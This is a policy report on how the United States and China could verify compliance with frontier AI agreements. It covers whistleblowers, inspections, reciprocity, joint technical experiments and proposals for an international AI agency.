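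Company accounts are a better source on China than worried Americans assume. ChinaTalk based much of its count of Chinese-made chips on company reports, and expects to learn more as chip makers sell shares and publish prospectuses. It considers this count more reliable than its figures for smuggled or rented chips. Chinese officials also like to announce progress. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a speech on a government website in which an official put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If the official was counting 16-bit operations, that equals roughly 1.6 million H100s, within the range of outside estimates.

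The gap is wider in the courts and the legislature. American lawsuits often put internal emails on the public record, and part of Google's AI infrastructure was described in open court at the trial of Linwei Ding. Chinese courts began posting judgments online in large numbers in 2013 but have published far fewer since 2021. American senators publicly questioned Nvidia's chief executive about smuggling, while China's legislature holds no comparable hearings.

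American reporters have also exposed secret government work, including the biodefence projects of 2001. Chinese reporters work under censors who can remove an article within hours, but information still leaks from Chinese companies. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed the company's computing infrastructure, how it trains its models and how Huawei's systems compare with Nvidia's. American employees are not entirely free to talk either. Baker and colleagues cite a report that leading AI companies had suppressed whistleblowers.

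Beijing can cut off many sources of information about China. In 2023 several Chinese data companies stopped giving foreign clients some corporate and academic records. An American president has much less power over newspapers, courts and county permit offices. The gap in what the two countries reveal is therefore probably small for commercial projects that Chinese companies want customers to notice, and large for anything the Chinese government has decided to hide.

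### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

Three of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose depend on people instead of devices. A large AI project involves many people, and any of them might reveal a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of the people who built the data centres, supplied the chips or funded the work.

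Suppose 500 people know about a violation and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 92 per cent. If the government instead uses 20 carefully chosen people, each with a 0.1 per cent chance, the overall chance falls to 2 per cent. In practice the decisions would not be independent, because fear spreads through a workforce, and all 500 people might stay silent.

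A whistleblower needs to know something relevant, be able to report it safely and have a reason to take the risk. Baker and colleagues would require a company to send its relevant staff on regular visits to a nearby office that the other side has secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a long visit did not identify a whistleblower. Employees could read the company's declarations about their own work on a closely guarded computer there and say whether they were true. Neither government's representative would see the screen.

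Scher and Thiergart would also offer asylum and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. They rate such programmes as highly feasible and say they could be ready in less than a year, which seems too optimistic for China. Beijing might thank a Chinese engineer who reported that a company was deceiving it. But if Beijing had ordered the deception, the engineer could be prosecuted under the secrecy laws, and asylum would not protect relatives who stayed behind.

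*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) provides the best evidence on who comes forward. It uses a random sample of 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers between 1978 and 2020. At least 90 per cent were insiders, and at least 87 per cent seemed to act partly for moral reasons. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation, and 13 per cent received death threats. Intelligence was the most common industry, with a fifth of the cases, and three cases involved the US National Security Agency. Even a very secret part of an open government can therefore produce whistleblowers.

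The sample is much less informative about China. About 73 per cent of the cases were American, probably because one of the lists came from a group in Washington. Every whistleblower in the sample succeeded in passing on a tip, so it can't show how many people tried and failed, or never tried. Beri and Baker acknowledge these limits, and suspect that their reliance on famous cases explains why only 13 per cent of the whistleblowers sought anonymity.

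The Soviet germ-weapons programme is a more worrying precedent. It employed tens of thousands of people in breach of a treaty Moscow had signed. It expanded rapidly from the early 1970s, but Western governments had no senior insider's account until Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989. By comparison, the New York Times revealed a secret American warrantless wiretapping programme in 2005, four years after it began.

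Even four years may be too long for AI. In Gan's model of a pause, a country that was behind could catch up secretly in less than six months once the pause had lasted two years. Among the cases Beri and Baker studied, continuing wrongdoing with a known end date typically lasted about three years. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a basic test for any AI check is whether detection would come soon enough to be useful. The prospect of later exposure could still deter officials who expect to be in office when it comes.

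Interviewers hope that people will accidentally reveal a violation they would not choose to report as whistleblowers. If a company has made up a training run, its engineers may give conflicting descriptions of it. The interviewers need to reach the right people, question them separately and know enough to recognise a bad answer. To protect trade secrets, Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to an agreed list. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

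Scher and Thiergart recommend holding interviews in neutral places with guarantees of safety. The UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq similar rights, authorising them to interview scientists in private and to take them abroad with their families. In March 2003 the chief UN inspector reported that inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews and 10 had accepted the inspectors' terms. Like Iraq's earlier obstruction, these refusals were poor evidence of guilt, and a Chinese engineer's refusal would be too.

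National intelligence, such as spying and intercepting messages, does not require the other side's permission, so it could work even against a government that had ordered forbidden research to be concealed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests first identifying the people and organisations most likely to do such research, then watching for unusual hiring or chip rentals. It also suggests sting operations, in which a false recruiter offers researchers work on a secret project. A government could run a sting at home, but a Chinese sting in San Francisco would be espionage.

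Inspectors have often confirmed what intelligence agencies discovered first. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. They also suggest that countries with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States and China to watch each other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, also expects both governments to insist on verification based on their own analysis.

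But China is a hard place to recruit informants. According to the New York Times, Chinese authorities killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's sources between 2010 and 2012.

All three layers would weaken if AI took over more of the work, because fewer people would know about a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Somebody could remove that training, but this would involve at least one more person who might reveal the violation.

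The layers also help protect the technical checks. To defeat a monitoring device, a government needs people who can find its flaws, and such people are scarce. A hardware security academic told Baker and colleagues that there were perhaps 100 to 200 researchers in the field in the United States, counting graduate students. The other side could identify many of them and offer each a chance to report.

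Some cheating would start below the national leadership. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on an online forum, describes a scenario in which Chinese regulators start by following a treaty and then give way to pressure from companies and local officials. They accept a slightly low figure for one training run, then a weakened test of one model. Whistleblowers and interviews would work better against this drift than against cheating ordered by Beijing, because Beijing might want to know about it too. The essay contrasts China with democracies, where separate branches of government let regulators enforce rules that powerful people dislike. American regulators also face pressure from the companies they oversee, but reporters and opposition politicians have more freedom to expose it than in China.

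### Where Washington sees more

Chinese developers reveal more than American ones about the models themselves. Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* describes the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models, which American officials can download and test. Chinese developers also publish technical details that their American competitors keep secret. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its hardware and the amount of computing used to train it. DeepSeek's report on V3 gave all three, including the 2.788 million GPU hours used on Nvidia H800 chips.

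An outsider can test such a claim for consistency. The earlier estimate put V3's training at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing that by the chip time in seconds gives

(3.3 × 10^24) ÷ (2.788 × 10^6 × 3,600) ≈ 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip.

That is about a third of the H800's peak speed at 16-bit precision, which is believable. If the result had exceeded the peak, at least one of the published figures would have been wrong. The test would not catch a developer who understated training data and chip time in the same proportion. DeepSeek's total also leaves out earlier research and experiments, so Washington still wouldn't know what else the company had used its chips for.

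Beijing has no comparable figures for the leading American models. The federal testing framework is unpublished, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative. Chinese officials can't learn from American newspapers whether a particular model passed a government test, so it is hard for them to distinguish strict but secret oversight from no oversight.

Chinese officials may also doubt how much Washington knows. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese users can remotely access computing abroad equivalent to about 1 million H100s (range 600,000 to 1.8 million). It asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their computing served companies based in China, and none would say. The new export rule should give the US government more information about some of this trade. But if American officials had to guess for years how much computing their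 own companies were renting to Chinese customers, Beijing could reasonably ask how they would notice a secret training run.

The owners of many chips outside China are also hard to identify. *How to Catch a GPU* starts from 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to a particular company. Chinese owners held 1.12 million of the rest, and other owners held 3.36 million. Some of those other owners are small companies known to researchers, but hundreds of thousands of chips or more have no known owner, and a free press does little to identify them if nobody investigates.

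Whether each government can control its companies is a separate problem. An American company can challenge a government order in court, and it may win, so Chinese negotiators would want to know that a promise from the US government legally bound OpenAI and Google. American negotiators have less reason to doubt that the Chinese government can control DeepSeek, but more reason to fear that the government would help the company cheat.

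### Does the type of government predict support for arms control?

There is little research on this question. According to a summary by PRC Prague, a peace research centre, a global study by Tobias Risse found that democracies supported controls on conventional weapons whoever proposed them, but supported nuclear controls only when democracies led the effort. If governments come to see frontier AI as they see nuclear weapons, democracies might be less willing to support a Chinese proposal than an identical American one.

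The finding concerns support for arms control, not willingness to admit inspectors. The United States refused inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001 while democratic allies in Europe supported them, and the Soviet Union accepted American monitors at Votkinsk while still a one-party state. A worldwide average is also weak evidence about two very powerful rivals. Risse has separately found that rivalry with a stronger country discourages states from supporting arms control, but that result concerns states that are not major powers.

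American officials may also use the worry about closed societies as an excuse to oppose an agreement. A Cold War study from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, quotes an analysis of American policy on anti-satellite weapons, which concluded that many officials who called a ban unverifiable in fact opposed any ban. SIPRI adds that most arms-control proposals raise genuine concerns about verification. One way to tell a real concern from an excuse is to ask objectors which additional checks would be enough. Someone with a real concern about China's secrecy should be able to name some.

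### Same rights, same visits or same confidence

American and Chinese negotiators could agree on "reciprocal verification" and still mean different things by it. They might mean the same legal rights, as in the whole-lab inspections that Choussat and Khoja propose, or the same number of visits, or equal confidence on each side of finding any cheating.

The choice can change which side has the advantage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States has 60 declared data centres and China has 20. One site in each country is breaking the rule, and an inspector who visits that site will notice. Beijing has a 50 per cent chance of discovering the American violation through informal sources and intelligence, while Washington has only a 20 per cent chance of discovering the Chinese one that way.

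| Meaning of reciprocity | Visits in the US | Visits in China | Chance of finding the US violation | Chance of finding the Chinese violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rights: each may visit half of the other's sites | 30 | 10 | 75% | 60% |
| Same number of visits | 15 | 15 | 63% | 80% |
| Same confidence | 36 | 15 | 80% | 80% |

If both sides have the same rights, Beijing has the advantage that Americans worry about. If both receive the same number of visits, Washington has the advantage, because 15 visits cover three-quarters of China's sites but only a quarter of America's. For both sides to reach 80 per cent, inspectors have to see 75 per cent of the Chinese sites and 60 per cent of the American ones, which means fewer than half as many visits to China as to America.

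Beijing might be able to accept an arrangement in which American companies receive 36 visits and Chinese companies 15. China has long argued that the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals should act first on disarmament, so it does not object to unequal duties when the heavier ones fall on a stronger country. Chinese officials could cite the figures to their public. The White House would have to explain them to Congress, and might find that harder.

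Beijing would be much less likely to sign a text saying that China needs closer inspection because of its political system than one that applied a common formula to every country. The formula could reduce the number of visits for any country that publishes permits, owners and power use for its sites. The IAEA similarly cuts routine inspections in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material. China has accepted more inspections of its chemical industry than any other country under a common set of rules, though it has complained about its share. Washington would need some way to test the records China published, since the Chinese government could have falsified them.

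The two sides would also argue about the 20 per cent figure. Washington could not prove how little it knows without revealing what its spies can do, and it would have an incentive to understate its knowledge. In this example, though, the dispute would have only a modest effect on the number of visits. Washington would need 16 visits instead of 15 if it learned nothing from informal sources and spies, and 12 if it learned as much from them as Beijing learns about America.

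Arrangements like this one would depend on relaxing the common assumption that arms control must preserve parity and symmetry, which an article in War on the Rocks questions. The magazine's article on AI verification cautions that while some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were equally vulnerable, a race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint.

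Hidden data centres are a much harder case, because visits to declared sites will not find them. In the example, China would still have a 50 per cent chance of learning about a secret American site, and the United States a 20 per cent chance of learning about a secret Chinese one. To make those chances equal, American inspectors would need more opportunities to visit undeclared places in China, based on suspicions that China might consider invented. In the nuclear test ban talks, China resisted a weaker right of inspection until other countries agreed that an inspection would need 30 of 51 votes.

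## Which measures could both countries accept first?

The United States and China could most easily begin by trying out verification equipment together and comparing how they test models. These steps would not reveal a company's secrets to a rival, but they also would not show whether anyone was cheating. Both governments have the most reason to refuse the checks that could detect cheating, such as visits to undeclared sites.

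### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

On 24 November 2026, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, twelve authors from China, the United States and Europe published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* through the Safe AI Forum. The paper binds neither government, but Beijing would find it harder to dismiss as an American framework because Chinese scholars helped to write it.

Shih and colleagues examine how the goals of AI governance can become concrete claims that somebody can check. "Frontier models should not help amateurs make pathogens" is a goal, and no inspector could confirm it. Under the imagined rule on danger tests, it might become three claims about one model:

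- The model with a certain fingerprint scored below the agreed limit.
- The testers followed the agreed procedure.
- The public service has run only that model since the test.

The paper discusses three complementary approaches to checking such claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. For oversight, an auditor could watch the test and question the staff who ran it. For proof, a zero-knowledge proof could show that the tested weights produced a particular answer. The infrastructure could include network taps and power sensors.

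Each approach can do something the others can't. An auditor can judge whether the test was any good. A proof still works if the auditor is dishonest, and a power sensor may detect a job that the company never declared. If each had an independent 50 per cent chance of exposing a false claim, together they would expose it about 88 per cent of the time. But they would not be fully independent, because a company could evade all three by moving the forbidden work to a secret data centre.

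Shih and colleagues acknowledge that some mechanisms are more mature than others. Outside evaluators are already at work, while proofs and monitoring devices still need development. The paper therefore calls for more research and testing, and for discussions with public authorities and companies. It presents this work as preparation for more capable AI systems, which may require more ambitious measures.

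It also considers how the two countries could do research that both would trust. Saad Siddiqui, a co-author, had called in March, in an interview published by Fudan University, for AI research institutions and national laboratories in different countries to work more closely together. Joint research could ease each side's suspicion of the other's equipment. It need not expose much, because engineers can develop a power sensor or a network tap using an open-weight model and chips that both countries already own.

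The closest precedent for joint technical work between the two countries is the exchange between their nuclear weapons laboratories in the 1990s. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998) lists "long-lasting, professional relationships" between the scientists among its aims. It also notes that China's weapons institutes had much less technical experience of arms control than their American counterparts. AI verification starts with a similar imbalance. A joint AI programme should begin with a written statement from both governments that the work is lawful and benefits both, to avoid repeating the later dispute over how to describe the nuclear exchange.

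### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union settled a dispute about verification by measuring each other's nuclear explosions. In 1974 they had agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, but neither had ratified the treaty. The Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. Many seismologists thought the American estimates of Soviet tests were too high. The rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries shock waves better than the rock under Nevada, so the same bomb seems larger when measured from a distance.

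The two governments also wanted different instruments. Moscow preferred seismographs, which work from far away, while Washington preferred CORRTEX, in which engineers lower an electrical cable into the ground close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and instruments measure how quickly the cable gets shorter. This gives the speed of the shock wave, which engineers use to calculate the size of the explosion. CORRTEX is more direct, but it requires the rival's engineers to work beside a live nuclear device.

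The United States and the Soviet Union tried both methods on two nuclear explosions. Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet test in Kazakhstan on 14 September. At each site, both countries took their own readings from cables near the bomb, and seismic stations recorded the explosion from further away.

In June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union signed new verification rules. If one side planned a test above 50 kilotons, the other could measure it with cables at the site and seismographs elsewhere in the host country. The rules also provided for devices to stop the cables from picking up signals about the bomb's design. The treaty took effect that December, 16 years after it was signed. By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test, so the Americans never used their rights on a Soviet explosion.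 The experiment had still helped to end the argument about measurement, and the scientists who met through it later worked together to secure nuclear material in Russia.

An AI version could use training runs. Each country would run ten short jobs on an open-weight model, tossing a coin before each one to decide whether to hide extra training in it. The visitors would monitor the jobs through their own taps and sensors, then hand over sealed answers before the host revealed the truth. Visitors who were only guessing would get all ten right about once in 1,024 attempts. The visitors' mistakes would be just as useful, because they would show how often the equipment misses hidden work and how often it reports hidden work when there is none.

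This experiment would start from a weaker position than the nuclear one, because Washington and Moscow had already agreed on a limit and were arguing about how to measure it, while Washington and Beijing have no limit on frontier AI. But technical work can come before political agreement. Daley gives the example of an international Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later used in the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban. Daley thinks two decades is too long for AI and suggests short, repeated trials, which each country might first hold separately or unofficially.

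### Three inspections or seven?

A joint experiment can measure how often a check fails, but governments still have to decide how much failure they can accept. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered the United States three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests. Washington asked for seven. Daley stresses that neither number came from a technical expert. The ban required inspections because seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but Moscow saw each visit as an opportunity for spying. The two sides never settled on a number, which was one of several disagreements, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

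An example with invented numbers shows how much the difference mattered. Suppose seismographs record 50 unexplained tremors in a year, and inspectors visit some of the sites at random and always recognise one where a secret test took place.

| Secret tests among the 50 tremors | Chance that 3 inspections find at least one | Chance that 7 inspections find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 14% |
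| 2 | 12% | 26% |
| 5 | 28% | 55% |
| 10 | 50% | 81% |

In the earlier example of North and South, a 25 per cent chance of detection was enough to deter cheating. By that standard, seven inspections would deter a programme of two secret tests, while three would deter only a programme of five or more. The number of inspections needed therefore depended partly on how many secret tests would produce militarily useful results.

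An AI developer might need only one forbidden training run, so inspectors may have a single violation to find. If it could be at any of 50 suspicious sites, they would need 13 visits for a 25 per cent chance of finding it, but only three if better instruments had already cut the list to 12. Chip tracking and satellite images can therefore take the place of many visits, which would suit two governments that are reluctant to admit inspectors. The number of visits is also a poor measure by itself, because inspectors learn little from a visit that ends at the lobby. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) looks for ways to measure how intensive verification is, and points out that verification tools are not all equal.

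Daley warns that demands for certainty can lead to more demands. A country that fears spying restricts access, which leaves doubts about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use those doubts to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Opponents of a nuclear test ban, for example, pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The method was real, but they made the most generous assumptions about how easily a country could use it to cheat.

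One remedy is to set the standard before either side knows how well it will do. For the imagined rule, the standard might be at least a 50 per cent chance of detecting, within 30 days, an untested model that serves more than a million people. A critic who wanted more access would then need test results showing that the checks fell short. Daley would also let the inspected country confirm what monitors collected, kept and passed on, though it is still conjecture whether that can work against a determined state.

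### Proposals from talks to a treaty

The most modest proposals leave out verification. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend that the two countries exchange technical best practices on cyberattacks, AI help with weapons, and unreliable AI systems, without any negotiation. They would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models from the discussions. Citing the Geneva talks that stalled in 2024, they also want each delegation to include technical experts as well as senior officials.

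The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published a similar plan called "AI safety in parallel" (2026). It assumes that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably not possible right now. Each country would do its own safety work, and the two could begin by sharing ways to test for dangerous capabilities. Either plan would make a later joint standard easier to write, but neither would show whether companies used the methods.

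The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington recommends that the US government use the same AI dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines for the risks of rapid growth in AI capabilities, and to prepare verification measures. National AI institutes would build the necessary technical skills together. The recommendations followed a call in July 2026 by more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies for the US government to prepare to slow automated AI research through international coordination. Preparing these measures would not commit either country to a limit, but if an accident made both governments want one, they would not have to spend years building equipment first.

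Panda and McKeon also want technical work to start before the politics look promising. They propose an expert verification exchange and argue that specialists in nuclear and AI verification need to talk more. Nuclear negotiators know how to turn a technical method into treaty language and lasting institutions, and Panda and McKeon think even the best engineering can fail at that step.

Checks on exported chips could begin sooner than checks on whole data centres. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) looks for methods that could work within about a year to confirm where chips are, who uses them and whether anyone uses them for a prohibited purpose. American officials, exporters or accredited auditors could do the checking. Avellar and Grunewald designed the methods to enforce American export controls, though they say the same methods could help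 to monitor a future agreement. The methods would give Beijing no information about American compliance and would not cover Huawei's chips.

At the far end of the range of proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes halting dangerous advances in AI. Under its draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitors smaller ones down to 10^22, and restricts research that could lead to superintelligence. The coalition would also track AI chips, monitor even modest clusters, and inspect suspicious sites. People could keep using today's AI systems.

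The limit of 10^24 operations is a hundredth of California's reporting threshold, and DeepSeek's V3 used about three times that much in 2024. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 1,000 H100s could complete a run of that size in 29 days. That is only a tenth of the computing power at which outsiders could probably detect an installation, so the draft depends heavily on tracking chips from the factory onwards. The draft argues that its plan would work if governments adopted it now, but acknowledges that better training methods could undermine it and that the political will doesn't yet exist.

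| Proposal | What it would check | What it would expose | When it could start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of best practices (MacCarthy and Schonander; Carnegie Endowment) | Nothing | Some test methods | The next round of talks |
| Preparation of verification (IFP; Panda and McKeon) | Nothing until the equipment exists | The design of monitoring devices | The next round of talks |
| Export checks (Avellar and Grunewald) | Location, users and use of exported chips | Chinese buyers and some of their work | About a year |
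| Oversight, proof and infrastructure (Shih and colleagues) | Specific claims about models and computing | Depends on the claim and the method | Research now; some methods need years |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | Chips, training and research | Almost all large-scale computing, and much about researchers | Only after a major political change |

### Would trade pressure help?

China has no obvious reason to sign an agreement that preserves America's lead. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will refuse any slowdown that would leave it permanently in second place, so Washington must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal.

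China changed course in the dispute over audit files, which gives the argument some support. In the invented case of North and South, South would lose 2 by accepting enough inspection to deter cheating. If it faced a threat of losing 3 in trade for refusing, it would lose less by signing.

But the threat has to be believable, and China can hurt the United States in return. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that American factories need for magnets and electronics. A government that signs under pressure can also cooperate as little as possible. Inspectors need that government's help every week to issue visas, unlock rooms and explain odd readings, and China has delayed American export checks for long periods without formally refusing them.

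Offering to relax controls avoids some of these problems, though Washington may not be able to make a firm threat or a firm offer. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them robustly, with a middle path more likely than either. If Washington enforces its controls unevenly and also trades them away for other concessions, Beijing can't be sure that refusing inspections will hurt it or that accepting them will lead to looser controls.

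Even if Washington makes no threats, Beijing should find a rule on danger tests easier to accept than a limit on training, because China is in second place. A pause would keep it there, while a testing rule would let a Chinese company overtake an American one as long as its models passed.

### An order of adoption

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence for each measure, and reasonable people could rate many of them higher or lower. "Readiness" means how ready the technology is, and "assurance" means how much a suspicious rival would learn about compliance.

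| Measure | Washington's likely objection | Beijing's likely objection | Readiness | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing test methods | Weak: may show which dangers worry it most | Weak: may import American definitions | High | Very low |
| Joint experiment on open-weight models | Moderate: trains Chinese engineers | Weak, if it helps design the equipment | Medium to high | None directly, but shows which checks work |
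| National totals of AI chips | Moderate: military computing | Strong: smuggled chips | High | Low |
| Release forms with model fingerprints | Moderate: needs an act of Congress | Moderate: files are confidential | High | Medium for open-weight models, low for closed ones |
| Secret questions in a sealed computer | Strong: theft or copying of leading models | Moderate: the chips are American | Medium | Medium |
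| Monitoring devices in declared data centres | Strong: customers and military work | Strong: possible backdoors | Low to medium | High for declared computing |
| Visits to undeclared sites | Strong: military secrets | Very strong: invented suspicions | High | High if intelligence points to the right place |
| Whole-lab inspection | Very strong | Very strong | Medium | High for limits on research |

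The measures that face the weakest objections give the least assurance, as we would expect from the trade-off between transparency and security. The joint experiment is the best early step because it could improve the devices lower down the table before either country has to allow them into a working data centre.

A workable order would make each step depend on the results of the one before:

1. **Share test methods and run the joint experiment.** The dialogue could approve both at its next session. The two countries move on when visiting teams detect hidden jobs in both countries at a rate agreed in advance, with few enough false alarms that an honest operator would rarely face an accusation.
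2. **Exchange chip totals and release forms.** Washington would probably have to promise not to use the totals to punish Chinese buyers. The next step follows when two successive annual totals agree with each other and with outside evidence, and American tests of downloaded Chinese models match the results on the forms.
3. **Test closed models in a sealed computer.** Each country would put a limited number of secret questions to the other's closed models. Besides Google's pilot, Lawfare reports a demonstration involving Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. The condition for continuing is that the method works on a frontier model spread over many chips, and that hired attackers from both countries fail to extract the weights.
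4. **Put monitoring devices in one data centre in each country, then in all the large declared ones.** The pilot should run for several months on real commercial work, with each side trying to cheat the other's devices, before anyone extends it.
5. **Allow a small yearly quota of visits to undeclared sites.** By this stage, both countries should have settled several false alarms without a political crisis. If they have not, an accusation about a secret site could end the whole arrangement.

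Whole-lab inspection would make sense only if the two governments later decided to limit research itself.

Engineers can build the equipment for later steps before the two countries accept the earlier ones. A serious accident could make both governments willing to skip several steps at once, and they could then use only methods that had already been tested. In normal times, if a condition is not met, the countries can keep the measures they have and repeat the trial. American tests of Chinese open-weight models, for instance, would be useful even if nobody had built a network tap that both sides trusted.

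## Must mutual verification come before a joint AI agency?

The United States and China could take all five of those steps without founding an organisation. An international AI agency would be a permanent body with its own staff and budget that did the checking for them, and other countries could join it. The argument for settling verification first is that such an agency would otherwise either have no power over the two countries that matter most or lose one of them when it tried to use its power.

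### Testing the argument

The argument assumes that an agency is worth founding only if it can check frontier AI in both countries. The IAEA is a partial counterexample. The United States and the Soviet Union helped found it in 1957 without letting it inspect their own weapons, and it has still been useful because both wanted it to monitor other countries. An AI agency could do similar work in third countries that host large data centres. But the newest dangers from frontier AI are likely to appear first in American and Chinese laboratories, and without access to them the agency could not enforce the imagined rule on danger tests where it matters most.

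Another assumption, which is mostly right, is that neither country will accept checks that don't also apply to the other. China has accepted one-sided checks from American audit and export officials, but only when refusing would have seriously harmed it. The United States has never faced comparable pressure from China.

If an agency insisted on a check that a founder had not accepted, the founder might leave, or it might stay and refuse the check. China refused the second Wuhan study and stayed in the WHO. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, complaining among other things that the organisation was not independent of its members' political influence. One case for each country is weak evidence, but it suggests that an agency might lose the United States and might keep China as a member that doesn't let inspectors in.

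The weakest assumption is that an agency founded without inspection powers will never acquire them. Some organisations have, as the aviation example below shows.

An agency meant to enforce limits on frontier AI in both countries needs checks that both have agreed to, but the equipment for those checks doesn't have to be ready first. The Chemical Weapons Convention followed this order. Negotiators finished the inspection rules in 1992, and a preparatory commission then recruited and trained inspectors before the OPCW opened in 1997. Shih and colleagues argue more modestly that verification could expand the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate.

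### Should something else come first?

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, would begin with regular meetings between technical experts. Red lines and limits on releases might be added to the agenda later, once the two sides had built a minimum of trust. Their model is the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, in which each country declared a policy it already favoured for its own reasons, so there was no bargain to verify. They can imagine the talks growing into a global institution, but they want it to remain "rigidly non-regulatory". They therefore disagree with the verification-first argument about both the order of steps and the kind of agency to build.

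Talks would help the two countries agree on common danger tests. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, also want Washington and Beijing to talk regularly. But talks can lapse, as the 2024 Geneva channel did after the American presidency changed hands. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says this happened mainly because the channel was staffed by generalists and did not include the institutions with technical capacity and authority over frontier models.

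The Carnegie Endowment's plan for safety "in parallel" relies on each country's self-interest. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) expects the most important decisions to be made inside each country, whatever the other does. Dialogue would give each side confidence in how well the other understands a risk, which is easier to judge in talks than the other's intentions. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus, and would walk away if Chinese officials offered safety measures only in exchange for looser chip controls.

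An example with invented numbers shows where this works. If a danger test uses resources worth 5 to a country and spares it 7 in expected harm, the country will test its models anyway. A country that postpones a risky model gives up 12 and spares itself 7. It also spares the other country 8, because accidents cross borders. Neither will postpone alone, since it would give up 12 to save 7. If both postpone, each gives up 12 and saves 15, a net gain of 3. But a country that goes ahead while the other postpones gains 8, because it gives up nothing. Parallel effort is therefore enough to get the tests done, but postponement needs an agreement with checks.

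The imagined rule contains both kinds of measure, since running the tests is a fairly small burden and holding back a model that fails them is a larger one. So the parallel approach might produce good tests in both countries and then break down the first time a leading model failed one. Sheehan accepts that the approach may prove insufficient and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly.

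Others would found a modest agency now to write standards and collect incident reports, and strengthen it later. The best precedent is the International Civil Aviation Organization, which wrote safety standards for about half a century before it began compulsory audits in 1999. Its auditors check whether each government properly supervises its own aviation industry, which is close to what the imagined rule requires. The IAEA also did little inspecting in its first years, although its statute already gave it the power to inspect.

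An AI agency that began with standards might never progress to inspections. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged yearly declarations since 1987 and still have no inspectors. Countries had a strong commercial reason to pass aviation audits, because their airlines could lose foreign routes if they failed. The AI agency would have better prospects if its charter described the later inspections from the start and set a date for deciding on them.

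There is Chinese interest in a similar arrangement. In November 2025 an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, organised by China's internet regulator (the CAC), proposed a UN-centred system of shared evaluations, early warning and emergency response, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. In an emergency, countries would suspend risky experiments and stop deploying models. Shared evaluations and warnings could begin without inspectors, but an order to halt deployment could achieve little without them, because each government would want to know that the other had obeyed.

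China has also founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which opened in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 members, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Xi called it an answer to the Global South, in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO is outside the UN system, though Beijing usually insists that arms control be handled at the UN. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep the bilateral talks separate from both WAICO and a US-led coalition suggested at the G7. If both bodies grow, the United States and China may each trust their own agency and ignore the other's.

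### What an agency would change

Under a bilateral deal, each country's inspectors check the other. If Beijing expels the Americans, Washington can expel the Chinese the same day. A joint agency weakens this threat of retaliation because its inspectors belong to neither side. However, other governments would trust its findings more. Few countries would take Washington's word that China had cheated, or Beijing's word about an American company, but they might believe a mixed team with nothing to gain.

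An agency could also inspect places that a bilateral deal can't cover. For example, Malaysia could join and admit inspectors to sites there that hold a Chinese company's chips. But each new member would add a vote and more officials who might read sensitive reports.

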